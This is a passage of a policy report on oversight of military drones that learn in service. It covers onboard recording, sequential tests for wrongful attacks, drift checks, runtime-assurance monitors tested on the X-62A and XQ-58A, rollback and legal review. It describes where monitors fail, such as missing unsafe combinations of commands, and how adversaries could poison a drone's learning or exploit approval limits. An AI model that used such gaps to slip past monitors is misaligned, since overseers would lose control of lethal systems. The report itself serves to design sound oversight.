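The American rules on retesting work only if somebody notices that a weapon has changed, so an army needs a monitoring system. The weapon has to record its decisions, the records have to reach analysts who can establish what really happened, and someone needs the authority to stop the weapon if the results are bad.

### What the weapon records

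Porter and colleagues recommend that virtually every autonomous or AI-enabled system have a "built-in infrastructure for recording data" (BIRD). At a minimum, the system records what its sensors received and what it did in response. People can't keep this record by hand. An observer might write "tank under trees" for two scenes that differ slightly in light and angle. If a drone attacked in only one scene, its behaviour would look random, although it was responding to a detail that the observer left out.

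The proposal also includes recording the steps between input and action, so that testers can find where an error began. For a drone, these might include the outline it drew around an object and the label and score it assigned. The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends this kind of recording, known as cognitive instrumentation. It is easier when the software consists of separate modules that pass readable results to one another. In one large neural network, it is unclear which internal numbers are worth recording.

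Recording everything soon becomes impractical. If each flight produces 10 gigabytes of data, 100 drones will produce 300 terabytes after 300 flights each. Porter and colleagues expect testers to record a great deal at first, then cut back to a core set of channels after fielding. The design should let testers add channels when an update arrives or when they investigate an accident.

A weapon that learns also has to record which parameters it was using at each decision, so that analysts can tell which version of the weapon made it. It should also record the vehicles it does not attack. The drone in the earlier example encountered 1,000 vehicles a month and went from missing 50 tanks to missing 100, but its log did not show the change. If analysts had labelled a random 200 of the vehicles it refused to attack each month, they would have found about 12 tanks in the first month and 22 in the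 second, which would have justified a closer look.

### Getting the records off the weapon

Analysts can collect a reusable drone's recordings after it lands, but faults may be more common on the drones that never return. Suppose 900 of 1,000 flights end in a safe return, and analysts find a navigation fault on 9 of those 900, or 1%. If the same fault occurred on 20 of the 100 flights that ended in a loss, the true rate across all 1,000 flights is 2.9%.

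A drone could send a short report by radio before it attacks. A 500-byte message has room for the time, place, target type, score and software version, and takes 0.4 seconds to send at 10 kilobits a second. But the enemy may be jamming the link, which is a common reason for making a drone autonomous. Transmitting can also reveal the drone's position. Jamming is likely to be worst where the enemy is most active, so analysts would receive the fewest reports from the hardest missions. They should record those reports as missing rather than assume the missions went well.

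The records need protection. Porter and colleagues warn that an enemy who reads them could partly reverse-engineer the system, and one who alters them could corrupt its training and evaluation. A recorder that erases itself when the drone comes down in enemy territory would protect the design but destroy the evidence of why the drone came down.

### Who labels the outcomes

A recording shows what the drone detected and did, but somebody still has to find out whether the vehicle it attacked was a tank. The unit that launched the drone knows the ground best, but it has reasons to report success, and the manufacturer has stronger ones. A separate team could work from a second drone's footage, later aerial images, reports from troops and claims by civilians. The team should label the target of each attack before seeing how the drone classified it, and should be able to answer "unknown".

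When wrongful attacks are rare, even a few labelling mistakes can make the recorded rate much too high. Suppose the drone wrongly attacks 1 time in 1,000, and analysts mistakenly mark 1 in 200 of its correct attacks as wrongful. The recorded rate is then about 6 in 1,000, and about five of every six attacks marked wrongful were actually correct. A second analyst should therefore review every attack marked wrongful, plus a random sample of those marked correct, since some of those labels will be wrong too.

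Monitoring a weapon that keeps learning takes trained people. Porter and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Pentagon was already struggling to find enough people to label training data. Civilian firms can send this work to large numbers of people online, but the Pentagon can't do that with classified images.

### Signs of change before the outcomes are known

Analysts can look for trouble before anyone has labelled a single attack, by comparing the scenes the weapon meets with the scenes in its tests. Banks do something similar to check whether new loan applicants resemble the ones whose records trained their models. They often use the population stability index. Its formula is the sum, over all categories, of

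(f − t) · ln(f / t)

where t is a category's share of the test data and f is its share of the field data. For the drone in the wooded hills, the calculation might look like this.

| Share of hull visible | Share of test scenes | Share of field scenes | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 80% | 30% | 0.49 |
| A quarter to a half | 15% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Less than a quarter | 5% | 40% | 0.73 |
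| Total | 100% | 100% | 1.32 |

Banks commonly treat an index above 0.25 as a large shift, so 1.32 is a clear sign that the drone's surroundings differ from those in the test report. It isn't evidence that the drone performs badly in them. The index would be 0 even if the drone had learned to attack bushes, as long as the scenery stayed the same. The software that measures the visible hull must not itself be learning, or a change in the drone's vision could be mistaken for a change in the landscape.

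To detect a change in the weapon itself, engineers can run two versions of the software on the same flight. One controls the drone, while the other only records what it would have done. Before an ordinary update, the recording version is the new one. For a drone that learns on board, it could be the last version that passed a test, frozen as a reference.

When the old and new versions of the weapon assess the same vehicles, analysts can concentrate on the cases where they disagree. If the versions assess 5,000 vehicles and disagree on 100, analysts need to label only those 100, because the other 4,900 don't affect which version is better. If the new version was right in 70 of the 100 and the old one in 30, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Analysts should still separate the cases where only the new version would have attacked from those where only the old one would have, because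 the new version could be right more often and still make more wrongful attacks.

Porter and colleagues propose using silent decisions to introduce risky abilities gradually, much as hospitals train surgeons. A junior doctor performs simpler tasks under supervision, and a senior doctor asks how they would handle harder ones. In their example, testers approve an autonomous aircraft only for reconnaissance. While it flies real missions, it records when it would have made an electronic attack. If those decisions prove sound, the aircraft may make such attacks, but at first a person must approve each one.

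A silent version's decisions don't affect the flight, though. If it can't identify an object, it might decide to circle for a better view, but it receives only the images that the other version collected. After the first serious disagreement, the rest of the flight is therefore weak evidence of how the silent version would perform. Analysts also miss any mistake that both versions make, such as ignoring a lorry under a new kind of camouflage.

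Testers can fill some of these gaps by bringing a few drones back to a range and putting them through a fixed set of scenarios. If learning has changed a drone's decisions in 5% of scenarios like these, a set of 60 has a 95% chance of revealing at least one change. Testers know where every vehicle on the range is, so they don't have to work out afterwards what happened. A live range also tests the camera, processor and parameters together, so it can reveal that a drone has learned to compensate for a dirty lens and misjudges what it sees once a mechanic cleans it.

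### A sequential test for wrongful attacks

None of these checks measures how often the weapon makes wrongful attacks in combat. For that, analysts can use a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. They update a running total after each labelled attack and stop the test as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without fixing the number of attacks in advance.

Suppose the drone's wrongful-attack rate was 1 in 1,000 when testers approved it, and the army wants to know if it has risen to 1 in 200. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real rise. The total starts at 0 and changes with each labelled attack:

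- after a wrongful attack, it rises by ln(0.005 / 0.001) = 1.609
- after a correct attack, it falls by ln(0.999 / 0.995) = 0.00401

The analysts raise the alarm if the total reaches ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89. If it falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25, they conclude that the rate hasn't risen and reset the total to 0.

One wrongful attack therefore counts for as much as about 400 correct ones. A second wrongful attack sets off the alarm if it comes within roughly the first 80 labelled attacks, and a third does so if it comes within roughly the first 490. If there are no wrongful attacks, the test ends after about 560 labelled attacks.

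To find the average length of the test when the rate really has risen, divide the average final total by the average change per attack. The total ends at 2.89 nine times out of ten and at −2.25 otherwise, an average of 2.38. Each attack adds an average of

0.005 × 1.609 − 0.995 × 0.00401 = 0.00406

Dividing 2.38 by 0.00406 gives an estimated average of about 590 labelled attacks. The true average is somewhat higher because the last wrongful attack usually pushes the total past the limit. A test with a fixed number of attacks and the same error limits would need about 1,340.

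If analysts can establish the outcome of only one attack in five, the fleet must make about 2,900 attacks to produce 590 labelled ones. About 15 of those 2,900 would be wrongful at the higher rate, compared with 3 at the old rate. If a fleet of 100 drones makes 10 attacks a day in total, the test raises the alarm after about 290 days. A drone that learns every night will have changed about 290 times by then, so the test works better as a backstop than as an early warning.

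The calculation also assumes that analysts are as likely to learn the outcome of a wrongful attack as of a correct one. If they learn the outcomes of wrongful attacks only half as often as those of correct ones, a true rate of 1 in 200 looks like 1 in 400, and the test will miss the rise more than half the time. An army could check for this by investigating a random sample of the attacks with unknown outcomes, if the sites are accessible.

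Wald's test is designed to decide which of two error rates has applied since the test began. If the error rate rises partway through, earlier correct attacks will have lowered the running total, which delays the alarm. A common variant, the cumulative sum chart, never lets the total fall below 0, which limits this delay. The chart gives more false alarms unless analysts raise the alarm limit.

### A fleet of drones that differ

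If the drones learn separately, a fleet-wide rate can hide one drone that makes far more errors than the rest. Suppose 99 drones wrongly attack 1 time in 1,000 and the hundredth does so 1 time in 10. The fleet's average is about 2 in 1,000, below the 1 in 200 that the test is designed to detect, yet that single drone accounts for about half of all the wrongful attacks.

Analysts have to find the bad drone by some means other than running a separate test on each drone. A drone that attacks once every 10 days, with the outcome established for one attack in five, would need about 80 years to accumulate 590 labelled attacks.

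Testers can start with the automated check on recorded scenes, which a computer can run for every drone. Live tests need a sample because an army can't recall the whole fleet at once. If 10 of 100 drones have changed for the worse, testers must draw 25 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one has, they must draw 95.

Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find a rare fault, so testers should also choose some drones deliberately. They should look for drones whose decisions differ most from the tested version's, that have flown the most since their last check, or that have been used in unusual places. Part of the sample should remain random, because a purely deliberate sample would miss whatever the testers hadn't thought of, and only the random part can support an estimate for the whole fleet.

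Porter and colleagues advised the Pentagon in 2020 to hold off on pursuing systems that learn in service, because they would need continuous testing. If somebody builds one anyway, they suggest rechecking it in tiers, much as armies recertify people. The unit would regularly run a simple check of critical behaviours, and an expert at battalion level would run a more detailed check less often. At intervals set by the programme, engineers would install a formally tested upgrade on all the weapons so that they match again. The weapons would then diverge only between upgrades, though each upgrade might also erase something useful that a weapon had learned.

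### How long to evaluate, and how often

Evaluation should continue for as long as the weapon is in service. A long good record justifies longer gaps between checks of a fixed model, provided the surroundings stay much the same, but most of a learning weapon's record comes from earlier versions, so it is a weaker reason to check less often.

The longer the gap between checks, the longer a fault can last. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day and the next check always finds it, it lasts on average for half the gap plus the time needed to get results. With quarterly checks and two weeks of analysis, that average is 59 days. For the fleet that makes 10 attacks a day, a rise in the share of wrongful attacks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 would mean about 2.4 extra wrongful attacks in that time. Weekly checks with two days of analysis would cut the average to 5.5 days and the extra wrongful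 attacks to about 0.2. With the sequential test alone, there would be about 12 extra wrongful attacks.

An army must also respond to an enemy's new tactics before the enemy changes them again. Porter and colleagues want testers to measure how quickly an adversary can learn to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can respond. If the enemy can devise a new trick every six weeks, an army that takes 59 days to notice each one will always be behind.

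Close monitoring needs to last at least one full year, since a drone fielded in June may not have operated in snow, among bare trees or under a low winter sun. After that, analysts can compare each January with the previous one to separate the effect of winter from that of learning. As with retests, they also need to compare the drone with its last tested version, or they could miss a slow drift in its behavior.

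Testers should check the drone when it moves to a new theatre, even if no check is due. They could run its software on footage from the new area before the first mission, then check it weekly until its results settle. The timing of checks should also depend on how much the drone is learning. A drone that flies three times a day may change more in a week than one in storage does in a year, so a limit such as "no more than 50 flights between checks" makes more sense than a date alone.

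### Who can stop the weapon

An alarm is useful only if someone knows how to respond to it. An army that grounds its whole fleet at every odd result will soon start ignoring the results, so it could instead match its response to the strength of the evidence.

| Signal | First response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of scenes has shifted | Test the drone on scenes like the new ones | Monitoring team |
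| One drone often disagrees with its tested version | Return that drone to the tested version | The unit |
| The sequential test raises an alarm | Require an operator to approve every attack | The commander responsible for the fleet |
| One grave incident, such as an attack on an ambulance | Suspend the version involved | Any commander on the spot |

The last row needs no statistical test, because a single attack on an ambulance should be enough to stop the weapon. Restarting the weapon should be harder than stopping it, and someone outside the unit should make the decision to restart it, since the unit may be eager to get its drones back. Operator approval is only a partial safeguard if the operators have grown used to trusting the drone.

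The Department of Defense guidebook does not cover organisational roles, including who may suspend a weapon. An army has to decide this before fielding the weapon. It also has to decide who will replace any suspended drones, because a commander without replacements will find it much harder to act on an alarm.

### The 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 parts of the Department of Defense about one AI project each for its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Three of the 10 did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The other seven said that it would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI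 Use Cases* (2026).

These answers do not measure how well the Pentagon monitors autonomous weapons. The projects included automatic target recognition, but also tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. The survey ran from June to August 2025, when some projects were at an early stage, and the auditors warned against generalising from 10 cases when the department had reported 378. The seven positive answers also describe only plans for monitoring.

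Officials might reasonably not know early in a project how they will monitor a weapon in service, but that is risky if the weapon learns. Porter and colleagues stress that engineers must build in the recording system from the start. If officials decide how to monitor the weapon only after the design is complete, they may find that it has no way to record data.

Monitoring is also a weaker obligation in the Pentagon's general AI policy than in its weapons directive. A 2021 memorandum encourages real-time monitoring of AI, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told reporters that it was a memo, not a department instruction. The office that promotes these principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to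 keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage, as the auditors had recommended, but had not done so by 22 October.

### Secrecy and contractors' rights

The survey also mentioned two obstacles that better planning alone won't remove. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the audit, mentions a Marine Corps response that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. Monitoring data from a weapon in combat will mostly be classified, so analysts may lack the software they need on the only systems where they are allowed to view the data. Secrecy can also keep one unit from hearing about a strange attack by another unit's weapon, which would limit the value of a shared incident record like the one the Senate's bill proposes.

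An Air Force response in the same survey said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. To protect their algorithms, the programmes that Porter and colleagues had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to let them install recording equipment.

The manufacturers' worry is understandable, because a log of every intermediate step could help a competitor copy the software. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, observed that a vendor may see such recording as an attempt to acquire intellectual property that the contract doesn't cover, or as a threat to its trade secrets. But if the army has only the manufacturer's word that a drone still behaves as it did in testing, it has no independent monitoring. This could also be a problem in the battalion, where Porter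 and colleagues expect that the expert who runs the detailed checks will probably be a field service representative, who often works for the manufacturer.

A contract could give the army each drone's sensor data, decisions and version records, along with permission to run its parameters on army test computers, while the manufacturer kept its source code and training methods. The army could then compare scenes, run versions side by side and count wrongful attacks, though it could not always find out why a drone had changed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones, and contract terms like these would be an obvious place to start. The army has to negotiate these terms before it signs, because the manufacturer has little reason to agree once army units depend on the drone.

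## Limiting what the weapon can learn

Monitoring detects a harmful change only after the weapon has made it. An army can also decide before fielding which changes the weapon can make. The strictest choice is to allow none. Looser limits let the weapon adapt faster, but testers can then establish less about what it will do.

### From no learning to open learning

A weapon that doesn't learn in service keeps its tested parameters, so testers only have to check how it performs in new surroundings. But it becomes less effective as the enemy changes. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that AI will "go stale" without regular updates in a conflict, and could end up worse than no AI.

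Batch retraining keeps the weapon more current and lets testers examine each version before its release. They have to repeat their work for each version, and the weapon always lags by the time it takes to collect footage, label it, train a model and test it. Shanahan expects updates within hours or days. He doubts that a central test centre could test them all in wartime, and raises the possibility of qualifying people in combat units to do so. A tester in the unit would know the local conditions, but could run only small tests and would be under pressure to get the drones flying again.

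Another option is to let the weapon learn only in functions such as navigation or aiming, and to freeze the software that recognises targets. Adaptive flight-control software, for example, has no part in choosing targets. Lockheed Martin has flown a system that adjusts an aircraft's flight controls in the air, and the next version will correct control errors through online learning, according to the company's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control*.

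Testers still have to check how the learning part affects the frozen part. Suppose a drone learns to fly lower, where there is less wind, because it uses less battery there. Its camera then shows vehicles from the side, and its recognition software, which engineers trained on views from above, starts to confuse lorries with rocket launchers. Testers would have to test the frozen recognition software at every height and angle that the navigation software could learn to choose. Freezing the recognition software also prevents the army from adapting quickly to new paint or camouflage, which may be the adaptation it most wants.

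Fixed bounds limit how far learning can change the recognition software. The simplified drone from the hills example scores each scene as a·H + b·G (H for visible hull, G for leaves), attacks at 0.5 or more, and left the factory with a = 1 and b = 0. Suppose engineers restrict a to between 0.9 and 1.2, and b to between 0 and 0.1. Raising either value can only make this drone more likely to attack, so testers can examine the two extremes, with both values at their lowest and both at their highest.

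| Version | Hull that must be visible before it attacks | Score for an empty bush | Score for the confirmed tank under trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reluctant (a = 0.9, b = 0) | 56% | 0 | 0.27 |
| Readiest (a = 1.2, b = 0.1) | 33% to 42%, depending on leaves | 0.10 | 0.43 |

Whatever the drone learns within these bounds, it will never attack an empty bush or the tank under the trees, even though the tank was a real target.

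This shortcut doesn't work for real networks. Two parameters have four extreme combinations, but 50 have about 1,100 trillion, and real networks have far more than 50 parameters. Most of those parameters also have no simple relationship to how readily the drone attacks.

Engineers could instead limit the drone's behaviour by keeping a frozen copy of the tested version on board and letting the drone attack only when both the frozen and learning versions would. The drone could then learn to hold fire, but not to attack anything the tested version would have left alone. Testers would look mainly for failures to attack, which could become so frequent that the drone hardly attacked at all. They would still have to check for wrongful attacks, because a drone that passes up more targets keeps flying and meets more vehicles, some of which both versions may wrongly attack.

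The loosest option is open learning under supervision, in which the weapon may change in any way while a person watches. Tests before fielding can cover little more than how the weapon tends to learn and whether the supervisor notices mistakes in time to stop them. The army loses much of what it wanted from autonomy, because the weapon needs a working radio link and an operator's attention. If 20 drones each propose an attack every ten minutes, one operator has 30 seconds for each.

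### Runtime assurance

All of these options restrict learning, but an army can also restrict what the weapon does, regardless of what it has learned. In runtime assurance, a separate, simpler and well-tested component overrides the learning component when it leaves set limits. For a drone that must stay inside a box on the map, the sequence might be:

1. The learning component proposes an action, such as chasing a lorry east at 50 metres a second.
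2. A monitor works out where the action would take the drone and compares the result with the limits.
3. If the action stays within the limits, the drone carries it out.
4. If it doesn't, a simple backup takes over and turns the drone round.
5. Once the drone is safely inside the box, the monitor returns control to the learning component or sends the drone home.

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the edge. An aircraft in a level turn needs a radius of

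r = v² / (g · tan φ)

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is its angle of bank. At 50 metres a second and a 45-degree bank, r is 255 metres, so a drone flying straight at the edge must start turning at least that far away. At 100 metres a second, it needs just over a kilometre. If the drone learned to fly faster, a monitor with a fixed margin of 300 metres would act too late.

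Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that avoids this problem by repeatedly predicting where the backup would take the aircraft from its current position. They tested it on the X-62A, the modified F-16 fighter mentioned earlier, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup. Their software doesn't switch abruptly from pilot to backup but blends the two:

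command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup's command

λ = e^(−βh)

h measures how much room the backup would leave before the nearest limit, and β sets how sharply the software intervenes. If h were in seconds and β were 0.1, the backup would have 5% of the control with 30 seconds left, 61% with 5 seconds left, and all of it with no time left.

Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-force that software was enforcing. The software completed all 14 tests. It kept the aircraft on the right side of a boundary line and, in the altitude test, between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the software's model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits, and the software intervened well above the floor, which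 took some usable airspace away from the pilot.

By the formula for error-free trials, 14 successes rule out only failure rates above about 19%. A mathematical proof that the blended commands keep the aircraft within its limits is stronger evidence, but it applies to a simplified model of the aircraft. The flights helped show where the model and the aircraft differ.

Simpler monitors can miss unsafe behavior. In July 2023, AI agents that had learned by trial and reward flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. Its software clipped any single command that was too large. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, found that this would not prevent unsafe combinations of commands that were each within limits, or a series of commands that swung the aircraft further each time. The aircraft also had an automatic cut-off for the AI, but testers couldn't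 easily change the cut-off's settings, so they could only test it by flying to the real limits.

Adding a monitor and a backup gives testers more to test. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems tells them to verify that the monitor can detect in real time when the learned model is unreliable, that control passes smoothly from the model to the backup and back again, and that the backup can do the job when it takes over. If the backup is a person, they must also check for problems with attention, fatigue and response time.

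The guidebook suggests that a monitor could also check whether the current scene is outside the range of the training examples. This check is useful for a fixed model, but a weapon that learns in service keeps adding examples. If the monitor's range expanded to include them, it would gradually stop flagging any scenes, so the range should stay fixed while the weapon learns.

### Limits that a monitor can and cannot check

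In the X-62A tests, checking the altitude floor took a single subtraction. Current altitude minus minimum altitude had to stay at or above zero. To combine several limits, the software used the one with the smallest margin. Limits on a weapon vary much more than these in how easily a monitor can check them.

| Limit | What the monitor must know | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fly no faster than 60 metres a second | Speed | A faulty sensor |
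| Stay inside a box on the map | Position | Jammed or faked satellite signals |
| Attack at most twice per flight | A count | Almost none |
| Attack only vehicles longer than 6 metres | Length | Awkward angles, or branches in the way |
| Do not attack civilians | Who is present and what they are doing | No sensor measures this |

Runtime assurance works because the monitor is much simpler than the component it checks. A monitor can read speed from an instrument, but it would have to infer from images whether the people in a lorry are civilians. The weapon's own software has the same task, so the monitor would have to be at least as capable as that software. Even a perfect image might not show whether they are civilians, since a farmer and a soldier can drive identical lorries.

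A second recognition model could still help by blocking attacks on vehicles it identifies as civilian. Suppose the learning component would wrongly attack 10 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles, and the second model correctly identifies 90% of civilian vehicles. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, only 1 wrongful attack remains. But if engineers trained both models on the same footage, both will often misidentify the same vehicles. If the second model recognizes only half of those 10 as civilian, 5 wrongful attacks remain. If the second model also mistakes one tank in ten for a civilian vehicle, the drone loses a tenth of its correct attacks.

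Commanders can also set limits that are easy to check and make harm to civilians less likely. They could confine the drone to an area they have good reason to think is empty of civilians, or allow it only two attacks per flight. The cap on attacks limits the damage from a drone that has learned to attack buses, although both permitted attacks could still be mistakes. It also prevents a drone that works perfectly from attacking a third tank.

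The backup needs as much thought as the limits. A drone hunting tanks can usually break off and fly home, but a gun that stops firing at an incoming missile leaves its ship undefended. The gun's backup might be an older set of hand-written firing rules.

### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A programme shows that engineers can change learned software quickly when the safety limits around it stay fixed. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes the aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. In 2022, the team upgraded the computers to run machine-learning models but did not change the trips. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, said that every test was therefore no riskier than ordinary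 F-16 flying.

AI agents flew the aircraft on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Engineers could swap one AI for another in minutes. An official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* said the design of the safety trips was a key reason updated agents could fly again within hours.

The dogfighting programme changed 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Its pilots started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

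Other flights apparently went less smoothly. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said at the event where Shanahan spoke that many of the AI's novel behaviours had excited its developers in simulation, but that test pilots shut the AI off when it tried them in the real aircraft. Stopping every unfamiliar manoeuvre keeps the flight safe, but it also prevents testers from finding out whether the manoeuvres work.

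The tests have since become more demanding. In April 2026, an AI agent intercepted a T-38 jet using live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had typically used simulated sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, after three months of integration and ground testing. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project that installed an outside supplier's agent and tested enhanced safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. A safety pilot still flies on every test, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

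An armed drone has no pilot aboard to take over. The published accounts also describe engineers updating the AI pilots between flights, so the programme is evidence of very fast batch retraining rather than learning in service. The 200 limits protect the aircraft, so they could stop an AI pilot from flying into the ground but not from intercepting the wrong aircraft.

### Certifying tasks and fielding in stages

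The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends task-based certification, under which a weapon qualifies for one task at a time, much as a trainee pilot qualifies for one kind of flying at a time. Testers certify the weapon only for tasks it has shown it can do in realistic conditions. The army can field it for those tasks while tests of the others continue.

Staged fielding orders the tasks by how much harm a mistake could do. The hills drone might at first only photograph vehicles, then propose attacks for an operator to approve, then attack alone in an area without civilians. Attacking alone on roads that civilians use would come last, if at all.

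Before letting the drone attack alone, the army might require it to observe 2,995 civilian vehicles in a row without proposing to attack one, enough to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If a fleet of identical drones observes 50 vehicles a day that analysts can confirm as civilian, this takes 60 days. But if the drones learn every night, the record combines results from a different version each day and may not describe any of them well. The army would do better to freeze one version, collect the evidence on it, and approve only that version for attacking alone.

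Learning one task can also invalidate a certificate for another. A drone that spends the winter photographing roads may lose some of its ability to track a moving tank. After a period of learning, testers would have to repeat the tests for every certificate, not just the one for the task the drone had been practising. Engineers could give each task its own software, but then nothing the drone learned on one task would help it with another.

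The early stages also don't expose the drone to every threat it may face later. An enemy has less reason to trick a drone that only takes photographs than one that attacks, and may save its best decoys until the drone is armed.

### Returning to an earlier version

If a later stage goes badly, the army needs to be able to roll the weapon back to a safe earlier version by replacing its current parameters with a saved set. This works only if engineers have kept that version with its test results and can load it quickly on every affected weapon. They also have to stop the learning and remove the examples that caused the fault, or the weapon may learn the same fault again.

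It can be difficult to tell which saved version to restore. Suppose analysts discover on night 200 that an enemy has been feeding a drone misleading scenes, starting sometime between night 120 and night 150. Even with a saved copy from every night, they have to go back to night 120 and lose 80 nights of learning, most of which may have been useful. If the last version to pass a full test dates from night 90, the careful choice is to restore that version.

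The old version may be out of date. If the enemy has repainted its lorries since night 90, the restored drone could miss many of them. Commanders may then have to choose between a version that attacks the wrong things and one that misses real targets. They could also suspend the drone until engineers have a better version.

Operators also need to know which version they have. On the XQ-58A, Bowers and Thomas found that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the AI was doing, and that "autonomy mode" didn't always mean that the AI was in control. An operator who doesn't know about a rollback could similarly expect the drone to attack half-hidden tanks as it did last week.

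### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device's AI before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

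The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application to sell the device. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each, but that some modifications still require one. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency as saying that guidance documents don't create legally enforceable responsibilities.

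A plan for the hills drone might allow retraining on new paint schemes. Each new version would have to hold fire on 2,995 recorded civilian vehicles, including farm lorries, and attack at least 90% of the tanks in a hidden test set. If it passed, the army could release it the same day. Changes that added new types of target, or allowed attacks with less than 40% of the hull visible, would fall outside the plan and go back to senior officials.

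Directive 3000.09 has no measurable line between changes that need a new senior review and changes that don't. This approach would supply one. It suits batch retraining best. It could also cover learning within fixed bounds, if every drone ran the agreed tests before using what it had learned. It doesn't suit open learning, because nobody can list in advance what the weapon will learn. Lawyers would also have to decide whether they could approve a range of behaviour in advance.

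The plan should limit how often engineers can retry a failed test. A version with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of passing. If engineers submit 14 such versions, each tested on fresh scenes, the chance that at least one passes is 51%.

Other parts of the medical model don't transfer to weapons. Hospitals can often find out whether software read a scan correctly, because the patient returns or has further tests, but an army seldom learns what was in a vehicle that its drone ignored. The Pentagon also approves weapons that its own forces want to use, whereas the FDA doesn't make or depend on the devices it regulates.

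The greatest difference from tumour-detection software is that an enemy can deliberately change its appearance to exploit the limits of what was approved. If it discovers that the drone's plan covers new paint but not new shapes, it can bolt plywood frames to its lorries. The engineers may have a retrained model ready within days, but they would have to wait for a new senior review before releasing it.

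## Legal review of a weapon that keeps learning

The main international rule on reviewing weapons dates from 1977, when weapons changed little after they left the factory. If an army approved changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical software, its lawyers would have to approve behaviour the weapon hasn't learned yet.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish its conclusion.

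More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but only a handful are publicly known to review their weapons. Others may do so in private. Few states are open about how they review weapons, according to Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. The United States has not joined the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons since before the Protocol existed. At UN talks on autonomous weapons on 2 September 2026, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol review weapons effectively, while some inside it have no procedure for doing so (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

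The narrowest form of legal review happens once, shortly before the state adopts the weapon. Britain reviews weapons at key milestones in procurement, and Belgium's duty to review begins when its forces study a weapon. Early reviews save money because designers can still correct an unlawful feature or abandon the project. But all of these reviews take place before the weapon enters service, and a weapon that learns keeps developing afterwards.

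### Why targeting law enters the review

In a traditional review, lawyers examine the weapon itself. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a soldier can aim it at a military target at all. A rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it, because a separate body of law, called targeting law, governs each attack. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions.

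When a drone selects its own targets, the commander relies on it for part of the targeting work. The lawyers must therefore establish whether it does that part well enough where the army plans to use it, and the rates of wrongful attacks that testers measure become legal evidence.

Lawyers have not agreed on a pass mark for those rates. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, while at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". Neither phrase corresponds to a percentage, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine should meet the human standard or a higher one.

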